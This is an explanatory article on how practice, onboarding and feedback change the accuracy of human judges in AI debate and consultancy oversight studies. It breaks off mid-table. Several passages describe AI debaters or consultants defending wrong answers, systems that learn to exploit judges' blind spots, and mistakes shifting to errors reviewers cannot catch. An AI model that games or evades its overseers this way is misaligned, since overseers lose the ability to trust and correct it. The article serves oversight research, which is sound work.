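# Training and learning effects among human judges in AI oversight studies

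## What human judges do in oversight studies, and how experience changes them

Human judges in AI oversight studies decide which answer to a question is right, or whether an AI system's output is acceptable, without being able to check it fully on their own. Researchers run these studies to learn how well people could supervise systems that know more than they do. Over the weeks of a study, judges learn the procedure, notice the AI model's habits and the quirks of the questions, and get tired. They may also get better at weighing arguments. A learning effect is a change in a judge's performance on later items caused by anything the judge learned from earlier ones. Some learning effects would help a person oversee a real system and others are useless outside the experiment, but both kinds raise the same accuracy figure.

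### Supervising a system that knows more

Developers train many AI models on human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score or compare a model's outputs, and the developer adjusts the model towards the outputs they prefer. The method depends on raters being able to tell good outputs from bad ones. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if raters cannot tell true from false, the method will produce models that merely sound truthful. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that still work when raters cannot make these judgements.

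Such a method is hard to test when nobody knows the answers, because nobody can check whether the judges got them right. Researchers usually use a design called sandwiching, which Michael and colleagues trace to a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra and a first implementation by Samuel Bowman and colleagues in 2022. Non-expert judges work on questions they cannot answer alone, with help from a more capable person or system that they have no particular reason to trust. The researchers know the answers but use them only for scoring. The name refers to the helper's position between the less capable judges and the researchers who have the answers. If the judges come close to expert accuracy, that is some evidence that the method would also work on questions with no known answers.

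The design needs a real gap in knowledge between judge and helper, and the simplest way to create one is to hide a text from the judge. Two of the three studies below did this with QuALITY, a reading test built on long documents. Crowdworkers read a whole document and wrote four-option questions about it. Other crowdworkers then answered the questions, some with unlimited time and some with only 45 seconds to look at the text. Both studies used hard questions about old science-fiction stories, which all the readers with unlimited time had answered correctly and most of the timed readers had answered incorrectly. They kept only two of the four options, the correct answer and the wrong answer that the readers with unlimited time had rated the best distractor. The helpers read the story, but the judges saw only what the helpers chose to quote. Because the stories are obscure fiction, general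 knowledge is of little use.

### One question under three procedures

An oversight protocol is the fixed procedure by which a judge gets information and reaches a decision. Michael and colleagues ran one question under several protocols, and the results show how far the protocols differ. The question is about a Russian spy in a story called "The Cool War": "Why did Pashkov sell small arms to the Cubans?" The correct answer is that he wanted to use the Cubans as a scapegoat for his own plans. The other answer, which is incorrect, is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

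In the no-argument baseline, a judge sees only those lines. Accuracy in this baseline measures how well judges do without help. On this question, they can rely on little beyond their knowledge of the Cold War, which if anything favours the wrong answer.

In consultancy, one expert argues for an assigned answer, which is usually correct half the time, and the judge may ask questions. Here the human consultant was assigned the wrong answer. He relied on Pashkov's remark to the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States", and repeated it whenever the judge asked for evidence of motive. The judge also asked for the best evidence for the other side, then the opening of the story, then the end. The consultant conceded that two Cubans were later arrested and quoted a passage in which Pashkov pockets an invoice from their table, but he never mentioned that Pashkov later plants it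 in a stolen car. After eleven speeches, the judge gave the wrong answer a 60% probability and suspected that evidence might be hidden.

Debate puts two experts, human or AI, on opposing answers before the same judge. The debater for the wrong answer used the same remark, but this time an opponent quoted the line in which Pashkov leaves the invoice in the stolen car. Over three rounds, the judge's confidence in the correct answer went from 50% to 30%, then 60%, then 99%. At the end, the judge commented that the scapegoat evidence came later in the story and that the other side had not contested any of it. Michael and colleagues picked these transcripts by hand to show the contrast, so they illustrate the protocols but are not evidence of how often debate does better.

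### Three studies and their results

For that evidence Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions between February and August 2023. Nineteen people took part, serving both as debaters and as judges: twelve undergraduates from the New York University debate team, six members of the research team and one master's student. Judges stated a probability for each answer and decided for themselves when to stop. Their score was

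$$S = \log_2(p) - 0.05\,t,$$

where *p* is the probability they finally gave to the correct answer and *t* the number of times they had asked for another round. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. One who reaches 90% on the right answer after two extra rounds scores about −0.25. The logarithm makes honest reporting the best policy, and the small charge per round stops judges from prolonging a session until they have read most of the story.

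With human experts, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The difference is just significant (p = 0.04) and remains barely so in a statistical model that accounts for differences in skill between judges. Consultancies also took longer, averaging four rounds against 2.7 for debates. With the number of rounds taken into account, the average consultancy judge scored lower than if they had answered 50% at the start and stopped. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, accuracy was about equal, at 78% for debate and 80% for consultancy.

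The team added consultancy only in June and the AI debaters in July. By then, the judges had months of experience with human debates, so the ten-point gap is between two protocols that the same people had practiced unequally.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) examined whether debate could work with AIs as the experts. Their main debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote sixteen candidate arguments for each turn, and a judging model picked the most persuasive. Software checked every quotation against the story and marked the ones that matched. Debates and consultancies both ran for three rounds with the same 900-word limit, so that neither protocol had the advantage of giving the judge more to read. The team recruited 30 people through an annotation company and kept 21 based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their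 decisions, without considering their accuracy.

In the main test, these 21 judges gave 953 judgments on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time in debate and 78% in consultancy. Debate accuracy did not depend on whether judges could question the debaters or only read a finished transcript. In 74% of the wrong consultancy judgments, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. In 67% of the wrong debate judgments, the debater defending the right answer had chosen poor quotations, which a better-trained judge could not easily fix.

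In the same project, judges who saw no arguments were right 60% of the time. The paper calls them naive judges for that reason, though they need not have been inexperienced. They took part in a separate experiment some weeks later, which collected 480 judgments on 24 other questions. Because many people answered each question, these judgments carry much less information than 480 independent ones would, and a few unusually guessable questions could explain why accuracy was above 50%. Michael and colleagues did not test judges without arguments in this way, but they did ask judges for a probability before they saw any argument, and in 91% of debates it was between 45% and 55%. This is some evidence that judges could not guess the answers, but a person who reports even odds may still lean the right way when made to choose.

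The debaters in Khan and colleagues' experiments were 2023-generation models, so the 88% describes how people fare with AI experts that are now three years old. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, as both debater and consultant. The researchers hid no text and relied on whatever gap in knowledge already existed between the model and members of the public. The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between two statements, read the arguments, and chose again. Each participant judged only one debate, so the figures don't include any learning from one debate to the next.

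Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate (p = .028). After consultancy it went from 51.25% to 48.75%, a change well within chance. The study had 507 human participants across five conditions, including group deliberation, so the debate result rests on only a fraction of them. The two groups also started ten points apart. The debate group began below 50% and so had more errors to correct. It finished about nine points above the consultancy group, a much smaller gap than its sixteen-point rise suggests. The 57.6% figure also doesn't show that newer debaters help less than older ones, because the judges here had beliefs of their own, about half of them had been selected for a mistaken view of the topic, and the debaters had no hidden story to quote as decisive evidence.

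### Five things that change in a judge

In the three studies, the number of debates per person ranges from one to many. The 21 judges in Khan and colleagues' study gave about 45 test judgments each, after seven trial batches that had yielded 2,362 judgments. At least five things can change over that much work.

The first is an understanding of the rules. A judge has to learn what a marked quotation guarantees, when another round is available, and that the task is to pick the right answer, regardless of who argued better. Mistakes about the rules are common enough to matter. In a quarter of the wrongly judged human debates that Michael and colleagues examined, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

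Most people think of a good overseer as someone skilled at weighing arguments. This skill includes recognizing when a quotation is true but irrelevant, noticing which claim an opponent has not answered, and asking for the evidence that would settle the matter.

Judges also learn a particular model's habits. In feedback sessions, Michael and colleagues' participants traded tips about GPT-4. One was to ask it to summarize the whole story, because it may reveal the right answer while defending the wrong one. Another was to be wary when it offered few quotations, or quotations unrelated to its claims. The accuracy figures suggest that GPT-4 did show signs of defending a wrong answer. Human consultants defending a wrong answer fooled the judges 40% of the time, while GPT-4 fooled them only 13% of the time. Judges erred more often when GPT-4 was defending the right answer. Khan and colleagues found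 a similar weakness while preparing their debaters, which sometimes conceded when they had the wrong side. Rewording a small part of one prompt spread such concessions to another 3% of the questions, so habits like this are a poor basis for oversight.

Judges can also gain knowledge of the question set. Michael and colleagues told their judges to pick the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct, and explained how the questions were produced. They acknowledge that judging in their experiment is partly a matter of working out what the writer had in mind. The way questions are selected may also give judges a clue. If a question qualifies only when hurried readers get it wrong, and the wrong option is the most tempting of three, then "prefer the less obvious answer" could help judges find the right answer. None of the three studies tested for that rule, but a judge might learn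 it without being able to state it. Such a regularity, like many of a model's habits, is an artifact, meaning that it reveals the answer in the study but would not do so in real oversight.

Fatigue is the fifth effect, and it mostly counteracts the others. A tired judge reads less closely and stops sooner. Michael and colleagues' scoring rule did not count the effort of judging another round, and they suspect this effort may explain why people ended debates too early.

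Suppose a person named Nora judges 40 debates between copies of one AI model on QuALITY questions. She answers 13 of the first 20 correctly (65%) and 17 of the last 20 (85%). The four extra correct answers could be luck, but suppose they aren't, and that one of them is on the question about Pashkov and the Cubans, which she would have got wrong in her first week.

She may get it right now because she understands the rules. In her first week she would have voted after the opening statements, but now she knows she can ask for another round, in which the invoice turns up. Or she may have become better at weighing arguments, and sees that a remark about disturbances near the United States is evidence of what Pashkov told his customers, not of why he sold to them. She may also know the model. She has learned to ask both sides for a summary of the story, and when she does, the debater on the wrong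 side mentions the planted invoice without being asked about it, as GPT-4 did when Michael and colleagues ran the question as an AI debate. Or she may have a feel for the questions by now, find the answer about harming the Americans a little too natural for a Cold War story, and settle on the scapegoat answer before reading any of the debate.

The record shows the same correct answer in all four cases. Nora may lose the third advantage if she judges a different model, and she will probably lose the fourth if her questions come from another source. Her knowledge of the rules will help her wherever the rules are the same, but she can learn them only once. Only the second advantage gives much reason to expect that she would do better with a real system, where nobody already has the correct answers. If she was tired by the fortieth debate, 85% understates how much she learned. Similarly, a judge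 whose accuracy never changed may have been learning and tiring at about the same rate.

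## Choosing between novice and practiced judges

Nora was right in 65% of her first 20 debates and 85% of her last 20, and researchers could design a study to produce either kind of figure. They could get novice judges by recruiting forty people with no experience of the protocol for one debate each, or practiced judges by training three people for a month and counting only the later debates. Each result would describe certain people at a certain stage of the work, not the true accuracy of debate, so researchers have to decide whose performance they want to measure before they recruit anyone.

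A formal model in *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* helps to show what depends on this choice. The model treats the human judge as a function

$$H: X \to \Delta Y,$$

which takes each question in *X* to a probability distribution over the answers in *Y*, because a person may answer the same question differently on different days. Around the judge is a procedure *M*, which covers when to consult the judge, whether to use counterarguments, and how to train the judges. The claim that needs support is that *M(H)*, the procedure and the judge together, is safe. Since training belongs to *M*, debate with a month of practice and debate with a ten-minute tutorial are two different systems. A result for one is only indirect evidence about the other.

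### Practiced judges

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell (2019) argue in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that oversight research aims to get the best judgments people can give. Most social science instead tries to describe how people ordinarily behave, so changing the subjects in a laboratory risks spoiling the result. On this view, a developer who finds that untrained judges fail can train them and drop the ones who still do badly, provided that this doesn't bias the results.

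Irving and Askell also suspect that debate amplifies a judge's existing strengths and weaknesses. Good debaters can greatly help a judge who is able to follow arguments they could never have come up with, but a judge who welcomes anything that confirms a prejudice may end up further from the truth than before. Debate would then work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below it. Irving and Askell call this only an intuition, since the range between clear success and clear failure could be wide and the threshold could differ from question to question. But if it is roughly right, researchers who tested only people just below the threshold would reject a protocol that could have worked with a little training.

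Some people may also be much better at judging than others. Irving and Askell hope to find, train or assemble "superjudges", much as Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project did with forecasters. Some amateurs in that project forecast world events better than their peers and many professionals, and remained better for years. Brief training in probability still improved ordinary forecasters' results one to two years later. The analogy is weaker for questions that nobody can answer, because forecasters eventually learn what happened, while judges of such questions don't learn whether they were right.

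The evidence for superjudges in debate is thin so far. In the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the two best judges made no mistakes in a combined 36 debates, and every judge in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. But these judges were picked out after their results were known. If the top two judged 18 debates each, someone with the group's average accuracy of 84% would have had a 4% chance of matching their perfect records. With nineteen people taking part, two such records could easily be luck.

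Researchers need a filter to pick good judges in advance, but they can't use one that relies on known answers when the answers are unknown. Irving and Askell suggest comparing a person's verdicts with those of other judges, or of people who had more time. Researchers would still need questions with known answers to check that the filter works. Khan and colleagues used a filter of this sort to select 21 judges, based on agreement and quality of explanation. Such a filter could remove a careful person who disagrees with a mistaken majority.

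The theory of debate also gives a reason to prefer practiced judges. The argument that debate favours the truth treats it as a game between players who play well. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Michael and colleagues told judges the correct answer after every debate to get as close as they could, with limited data, to the equilibrium between human players. Judges' first attempts are a poor guide to that equilibrium because the judges are still working out how to respond to debaters.

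What a judge should make of an unanswered claim shows why experience matters here. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, that an opponent never manages to rebut a true claim, and that the opponent rebuts a false one with probability *q*. The probability that a claim is true, given that nobody rebutted it, is then

$$\frac{1}{2-q}.$$

If opponents catch half of all false claims, an unanswered claim is 67% likely to be true, and if they catch 95%, it is 95% likely to be true. A judge who has watched the same debaters for months can estimate how often they catch false claims, but a novice can't. Michael and colleagues expect that as debaters improve and judges learn how good they are, a failure to refute a claim could count as proof of it. Their own debaters were not yet that reliable. In 21% of the wrongly judged human debates, the debater defending the right answer had not responded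 to the opponent, so a judge who treated silence as strong evidence would have been misled.

Judges also settle on shared habits. The original proposal for debate required judges to vote against any debater caught lying. Michael and colleagues dropped that rule because an honest debater may misread a story, and instead asked judges for the most accurate probability. Their judges still came to decide firmly against anyone they caught in an obvious lie. A study with one debate per person would not show this habit, and its debaters would have less reason to fear being caught.

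Bowman's 2023 slides, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, describe a version of this plan for real use. Judges train in a domain where the researchers know the answers, and they get feedback on whether their own answers are correct. The AI debaters train on the judge's confidence in their answers. Judges can decline to give a confident verdict if neither side makes a convincing case. The plan depends on judges keeping their skill outside the training domain. Irving and Askell say explicitly that if judging ability does not carry over between subjects, there is little reason to trust it on the new questions and arguments that highly capable systems will bring.

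### Novices

The simplest argument for using novice judges is that many of the people who oversee AI systems will have little training. That forecast is plausible, but the best-known estimate of how many people will be needed only partly supports it. Irving and Askell could not rule out a need for thousands to tens of thousands of people, giving millions to tens of millions of short answers and judgments. An organization of that size would struggle to give everyone months of coaching. But the same figures imply roughly a thousand judgments per person, and nobody is still a novice after that many. The estimate is therefore a better reason to study people with brief training than people with no experience. The real novices will be people who occasionally approve an AI system's work as a small part of another job.

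A better argument for novice judges is that practiced judges in studies often get feedback that real overseers lack. On the questions where oversight matters most, nobody can tell the judge afterwards who was right, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback they gave may be missing when people use debate in practice. A judge who has had 40 corrections in a study may therefore be better prepared than any real overseer. This is a reason to avoid corrected judges, but it doesn't show that novices are the right substitute. A real overseer may have made hundreds of judgments without ever learning which were wrong, and may have grown confident in bad habits. Neither a study in which each judge sees one debate nor a study with constant feedback tests a judge like that.

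Practice can also teach artifacts. Novices have had no chance to pick these up during the study, so their results are easier to interpret.

Practice can also close the knowledge gap between judges and debaters that the study depends on. Someone who judges fifty debates about chemistry will probably learn some chemistry, especially since each debater has an interest in exposing the other's errors. Michael and colleagues list this among the difficulties of collecting judgments at scale. They avoided it by letting each person judge only one question per story, which works because one science-fiction story reveals almost nothing about the next. Researchers who use medicine or law have no such easy solution, and may need new judges because practiced ones have learned too much about the subject.

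Novices can each contribute only a few judgments before they stop being new, so a study that uses them needs many recruits. Some of their errors will come from confusion about the rules, so a low score may be due to the instructions. A study with practiced judges needs fewer recruits but far more time. Michael and colleagues took nearly a year from their first pilots to their final results.

### Systems that adapt to their judges

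Both arguments assume that the debates in the study resemble those overseers will face, which may not be true if developers train AI systems on the judges' verdicts. Irving and Askell note that a randomly chosen judge would not face randomly chosen debaters. The debaters that matter for a given judge are those that have learned to help that judge or to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI agents do safety research, optimization pressure concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose an AI system's mistakes come in ten equally common kinds, and a reviewer always catches nine kinds and never the tenth. A study would record a detection rate of 90%. The developer then trains the system on the reviewer's verdicts, which discourages the nine kinds but not the tenth. If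 the training works perfectly, the system makes a tenth as many mistakes and the reviewer catches none of them, so the 90% rate no longer applies even though the reviewer's skill hasn't changed.

Training the reviewer to spot the tenth kind would help until the system found an eleventh. Bowman asks in a set of slides whether human judging has important blind spots that training cannot remove, and nobody has shown that it has none. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list biased and context-sensitive judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision. More judges won't necessarily help either. In the formal model above, enough repeated queries can average out noise, but the procedure also has to stay safe when *H* is consistently wrong in one direction.

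Neither novices nor practiced judges represent people who face a system optimized against them. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their own result. Their debaters may have missed a dishonest strategy that defeats debate, in which case the 84% result is partly due to mistakes on the dishonest side. Human debaters may also lie badly because they dislike lying or have had little practice at it, and Irving and Askell warn that honest victories over such opponents are misleading.

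Experiments from 2026 with machine judges show how much can depend on whether the judge adapts too. The judge was a small neural network that saw only 4 of an image's 36 squares. An agent that saw the whole image said what it showed and chose squares to support that claim. The agent chose all four squares in consultancy, while in debate an opponent chose two of them.

One group of judges learned from randomly chosen squares and then stopped learning, so they had never seen evidence chosen to persuade them. With these judges, more capable consultants named the right answer less often on all six sets of images, with drops between 3.1% and 22.8%, while accuracy under debate stayed roughly the same. A second group kept training on the squares that the agents chose and learned to expect selective evidence. With this group, debate was only about as effective as consultancy. An experimenter using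 only the first group would have recommended debate against strong agents, but the second group's results would have given little reason to prefer it.

The network is a limited analogy for human judges. It got the correct label after every round of a long training run, which no human judge could get on the questions that matter. It also had no opinions to defend and read no arguments. An experimenter can warn people, unlike the network, that a consultant may be hiding something, though they may not act on the warning. The experiments give a reason to check whether the ranking of two protocols depends on the judges' training, but they don't predict what the check would find in people.

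Work with language models suggests that debate can keep its advantage over consultancy when the judge is better calibrated. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the AI judge that Khan and colleagues used alongside their human judges accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time, which made consultancy look worse as consultants became more persuasive. A follow-up project trained a better-calibrated AI judge, and debate was still the only protocol in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate.

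In a human study, researchers should finish training the judges first, then let the debaters practice against judges with that training, and only then collect test judgments. If the debaters practiced only against novices, a trained judge may score high only because the debaters had not prepared for trained judges.

### Which job the study is about

Much of the disagreement about judges comes from people having different future jobs in mind for them. A crowd rater belongs to a large pool of people who assess short outputs after brief instructions. A professional reviewer checks important work, such as code or safety research, as a main part of their employment. A person who serves as a source of labels makes judgments that a developer uses to train an AI judge, which then takes over most of the judging.

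The case for using novice judges is strongest in studies of crowd raters, but it covers only the raters' first days of work. A study should give newcomers the instructions that real raters would get, then track some of them as they judge more items without being told the answers. Individual accuracy also matters less for crowd raters, because a developer can combine their ratings. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, asks whether it would help to give less weight to unconfident ratings or to poorly calibrated raters. Even with a simple majority vote, if nine raters are each right 65% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 83% of the time. But on a question that fools most people, so that each rater has only a 35% chance of being right, the majority is right just 17% of the time. A crowd study therefore needs to report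 which questions fool most raters, as well as average accuracy.

The staffing argument for novices is weak for professional reviewers, since an employer can afford to train them. The argument about missing feedback still applies, because reviewers will learn about some errors when something breaks and never hear about others. Years of checking human work may also leave them unprepared for the errors of AI agents, which *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* predicts won't resemble human ones. Subject expertise doesn't guarantee good judging either. Irving and Askell cite evidence that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts. A study of professional review should use people with the relevant background, train them on planted errors, and test them on work from systems that have had a chance to adapt.

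The case for practiced judges is strongest when their judgments serve as training labels. Michael and colleagues propose recruiting skilled judges who are not experts in the subject and giving them continuous feedback and calibration training, which teaches them to match their stated confidence to how often they are right. Their judgments would train an AI judge, and AI debaters would then learn by arguing against copies of themselves before that judge. People would keep judging new subjects and stronger debaters, to keep the debaters from coming to rely on the AI judge's mistakes. In this setup, the developer chooses the judges and needs far fewer of them than a crowd. *Empirical Progress on Debate* still predicts that debate will need many people and much feedback, with investment on the scale of existing pipelines for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

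When training questions have known answers, an AI judge can be trained on those answers instead of on fallible human judgments. Michael and colleagues worry that such a judge might answer from what it already knows and ignore the debate. Training it on human judgments might prevent that, though they are unsure it would be enough. Artifacts are also most dangerous when human judgments are used to train an AI judge. If the human judges have learned that the less obvious answer is usually correct, the AI judge can learn this from them and apply it in every debate it scores.

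Researchers who don't know which job they are studying, or who want a result that covers several, can run both groups. They can assign recruits at random to training or no training and give everyone the same test items, preferably as finished transcripts so that the debaters can't treat the groups differently. This design is practical if the only question is what training adds. A study needs about 220 independent judgments per group, or 440 in total, to have the conventional 80% chance of distinguishing 78% accuracy from 88%. Finding out whether training changes debate's advantage over consultancy by ten points takes roughly four times as many, about 1,700 in total, and half of those must come from people who are still new to the task.

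| Future job | Judges to recruit | Training regime |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd rater | Newcomers from the pool that would do the real work | The real job's brief instructions; no correct answers during the test; follow some judges through many more items |
| Professional reviewer | People with the relevant professional background | Extended practice on planted errors with feedback; then a test without feedback on work from systems adapted to trained reviewers |
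| Source of labels for an AI judge | Skilled judges without expertise in the subject | Calibration training and continuous feedback where answers are known; then checks on new subjects and stronger debaters |
| Undecided, or several of these | Both groups, drawn at random from one pool of recruits | Brief instructions for one group and full training for the other; the same test items for both |

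## Onboarding: instructions, tutorials and practice items

Researchers have to teach every judge the procedure before any judgment counts. Onboarding usually starts with written instructions and ends with practice items, which researchers leave out of the results. If judges learn too little, their errors on test items partly reflect confusion about the rules, but onboarding that teaches too much may give them knowledge about the questions that no real overseer would have.

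### Explaining the task and the experts

Instructions should begin with what the judge is deciding. Someone who believes they are scoring a debating contest will vote for the better speaker, even if they suspect that the other side is right. An accuracy figure won't reveal this mistake, but written explanations can, if a judge keeps praising a debater's style and never mentions the evidence.

Judges also need to know that an expert may be defending a wrong answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people whether claims about COVID-19 were true or false. In the consultancy sessions, GPT-4o argued for a randomly chosen verdict, so it was wrong about half the time. Their figures imply that judges agreed with the consultant in 84% of sessions when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. Some judges may not have understood that the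 consultant could be wrong, or they may have known and found it persuasive anyway. To tell these apart, researchers can ask judges how likely the consultant is to be right before they read its first argument, since anyone who has understood the setup will say about 50%.

How often consultants defend the right answer matters because judges combine that rate with what they read. Suppose consultants produce a certain kind of quotation twice as often when they are defending the right answer. After reading one, a judge who started from even odds should be 67% confident in the consultant's answer, while a judge who assumed that nine in ten consultants defend the right answer should be 95% confident. If the instructions don't give the rate, these judges will differ because they guessed differently about the experiment. Real overseers won't know how often a system misleads them, so disclosing the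 rate makes the study somewhat less realistic. But judges will assume some rate anyway, so withholding it mostly adds noise.

Researchers shouldn't tell judges exactly how many consultants will be dishonest. A judge who knows that six of twelve consultants are dishonest, and has already accepted six, has a reason to reject the rest without reading them. Khan and colleagues avoided this by randomizing separately whether each consultant was honest or dishonest. Some judges therefore met more dishonest consultants than others, so the team averaged accuracy with honest consultants and accuracy with dishonest ones. A judge who was right with all eight honest consultants and one of four dishonest ones has a raw accuracy of 75%, but 62.5% on this measure.

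The instructions should also explain what a verified quotation guarantees. Khan and colleagues showed judges quotations in green if they matched the story and in yellow if they didn't. A green quotation is in the story, but it may be out of context or irrelevant. Judges can go wrong by ignoring the colours or treating green as proof of the debater's claim.

With the original instructions, the team's AI judges made the first mistake, accepting unverified quotations as readily as verified ones. The researchers found this by changing only the labels in finished transcripts. After they made the instructions more explicit, the judges' accuracy fell, as it should, when the honest debater's quotations lost their verified label. Researchers could run the same test on people by relabelling a quotation in a practice transcript.

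Deciding how much to tell judges about where the questions came from is harder. Judges need to know the standard for a correct answer, such as what the question's writer intended. But a judge who knew that Khan and colleagues had picked questions that hurried readers got wrong could start favouring the less obvious answer. Rahman and colleagues gave their AI experts reliable sources for the true verdict and misinformation sources for the false one. Judges who knew this could have ignored the arguments and compared the outlets. Although checking sources is a good habit, sources rarely divide so neatly outside an experiment. It seems best to tell judges whatever they need to understand the question, but not how the researchers selected the items.

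### Worked transcripts

A worked transcript shows judges how to apply the rules, with notes on which evidence decided the outcome. However, judges may also copy features of the example that have nothing to do with good judging.

The best-known evidence on how examples in instructions affect workers comes from people who write questions. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 language benchmarks whose questions crowdworkers wrote after reading instructions with a few examples. The researchers identified by hand the most common word pattern in each set of examples. On average, 72.7% of the examples followed that pattern, as did 60.5% of the questions the workers wrote. In one dataset about the duration of events, all three examples contained "how long", as did 87.6% of the test questions.

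These figures don't prove that the examples were responsible, since "how long" is a natural way to ask about duration. The team therefore asked ten graduate students to write questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples in the instructions. "How long" appeared in 68% of the duration questions written with examples and 38% of those written without. For the other task, 32% of the questions written with examples asked for a name, compared with 8% of those written without. The sample was small, but both differences are large.

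Judges may copy examples in the same way, but this is an inference, because nobody in this experiment judged anything. Suppose a tutorial uses the debate about "The Cool War", in which the honest debater wins by quoting a passage from later in the story. A judge might learn the useful habit of looking for passages that a debater left out, or might mistakenly learn to trust whoever quotes the later passage.

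Parmar and colleagues recommend keeping a varied pool of examples and showing each worker a different random sample. For judges, the pool should include a debate in which the honest side argues badly and a consultancy with an honest consultant, so that nobody learns to reject every consultant. Random samples also let researchers detect when judges copy an example. If judges who saw "The Cool War" side with late quotations more often than judges who saw something else, they have learned a bad rule from it. Simply adding more examples may not help. In five of the datasets, which had relatively many examples, workers used the pattern even more often than the instructions did.

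### Checking that judges understood

Many studies follow the tutorial with a short quiz, which catches people who skipped the text. But people can guess the answer to a question like "Could the consultant be defending a wrong answer?" from its wording, and those who answer correctly may still not act on what the answer tells them.

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, show how much a quiz of this kind could miss. They taught crowdworkers when to let a simulated AI system answer a question about a passage for them. The AI was always right on some topics, such as soccer or music, and always wrong on others. Fifty workers saw two tutorial examples, then answered nine teaching items with feedback, writing down after each one what they had learned about the AI. They then took a 15-item test without feedback.

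Only 25 of the 50 workers drew the right lessons. Another 14 wrote lessons that were too broad, too narrow, or about the wrong feature of the questions, and 11 wrote something irrelevant. Workers with accurate lessons scored 62.8 out of 100 on the test, against 53.5 for the others. Part of this gap may be because careful readers both write better lessons and answer more questions correctly. Even the workers with accurate lessons often didn't follow them.

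The taught group as a whole scored 58.2 and an untaught group of 50 scored 57.6, though the untaught group had the advantage of seeing the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Taught workers did better than untaught ones on questions they answered themselves (67.6 against 57.6) but worse on questions they left to the AI (50.7 against 57.8). The average score in an oversight study could also hide opposite effects like these if training made judges better at rejecting dishonest consultants but worse at accepting honest ones, so researchers should report results for honest and dishonest consultants separately.

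In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) used an algorithm, rather than workers' own observations, to find groups of items on which people relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model then described each group. Participants first practiced alone, then read a card listing the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on particular kinds of items. In each lesson they answered an example, learned whether they and the AI were right, and read the rule for that group. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong. Compared with no onboarding, the procedure improved accuracy by 5.2% when people looked for traffic lights in blurred images. It had no effect on multiple-choice questions, so researchers can't assume that a procedure that works on one task will work on another.

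These lessons suit a team that will keep working with the same model, but in an oversight study judges would mainly learn how that model tends to behave.

Researchers can ask judges to explain in their own words what a green quotation guarantees and what the consultant is trying to do, and then to apply the rules to a short transcript. This checks understanding better than a yes-or-no quiz. Researchers should record the first attempt, correct any mistakes and let the judge continue. If many people fail the same question, the instructions are probably at fault. If people can retry until they pass, the final pass rate doesn't measure how well they understood.

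### Practice items

Khan and colleagues gave their 30 recruits a week of practice. The recruits were fluent English speakers whom the annotation company had vetted for general reasoning, and they earned $35 an hour. Each answered 24 questions, six in each of four formats: interactive debate, interactive consultancy, finished debate transcripts and finished consultancy transcripts. They saw the correct answer after each judgment. The practice questions were all easy and about *Slate* magazine articles, whereas the main experiments used hard questions about science fiction.

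The team had judges practice on easy questions with known answers because they wanted a method that would then work on hard questions without known answers. Judges never saw a correct answer from the hard set, so they couldn't learn its quirks from feedback. However, easy practice can give judges the wrong expectations. If accuracy falls from the last practice items to the first test items but confidence doesn't, the judges probably haven't noticed that the task became harder.

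Practice also showed that many judges misunderstood the scoring and thought they would do best by always giving the maximum confidence. They saw a quadratic score, which penalizes judges according to the squared gap between their stated confidence and the outcome. With a penalty of $(1-p)^2$, where *p* is the probability given to the correct answer, a judge who is 70% sure expects to lose 0.21 points by saying 70% and 0.27 by saying 95%. The score therefore rewards honesty, as Michael and colleagues' logarithmic rule did. Judges who made this mistake would give reports bunched at the 95% cap, however often they were right.

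The team removed the score, told judges to match their confidence to their accuracy, and had them spend one to two hours on a calibration game. In the main debates, judges were evidently no longer overconfident and were, if anything, underconfident. Without a comparison group, it isn't clear that the game was the reason.

A smaller study might use 12 practice items, with six consultancies and six debates spread over three levels of difficulty. Each level has one consultancy with an honest consultant, one with a dishonest consultant, one debate in which the honest debater speaks first, and one in which the honest debater speaks second. A judge who believes every consultant will get half the consultancies right, and a judge who always picks the first debater will get half the debates right. Pilot judges should set the difficulty levels, because researchers who know the answers are bad at estimating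 how hard an item is.

Each kind of item appears only once, so the set can't show which kind a particular judge finds difficult. But 30 judges give 30 judgments of each item. If nearly all of them fail the same item, the researchers should check that item and the instructions for flaws before blaming the judges.

### Pass rules and who is left

Suppose researchers admit anyone who gets at least 9 of the 12 items right. If a judge has the same probability *a* of being right on each item, the chance of passing is

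$$\sum_{k=9}^{12} \binom{12}{k} a^k (1-a)^{12-k}.$$

Someone who guesses, with *a* = 0.5, passes about 7% of the time. A judge whose true accuracy is 75% passes about 65% of the time, so the rule rejects roughly 35% of judges who are as good as the pass mark seems to require. Changing the pass mark reduces one of these errors but increases the other, while adding items can reduce both.

| Practice set | Pass mark | Pure guessers admitted | Judges with 75% accuracy rejected |
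|---|---|---|---|
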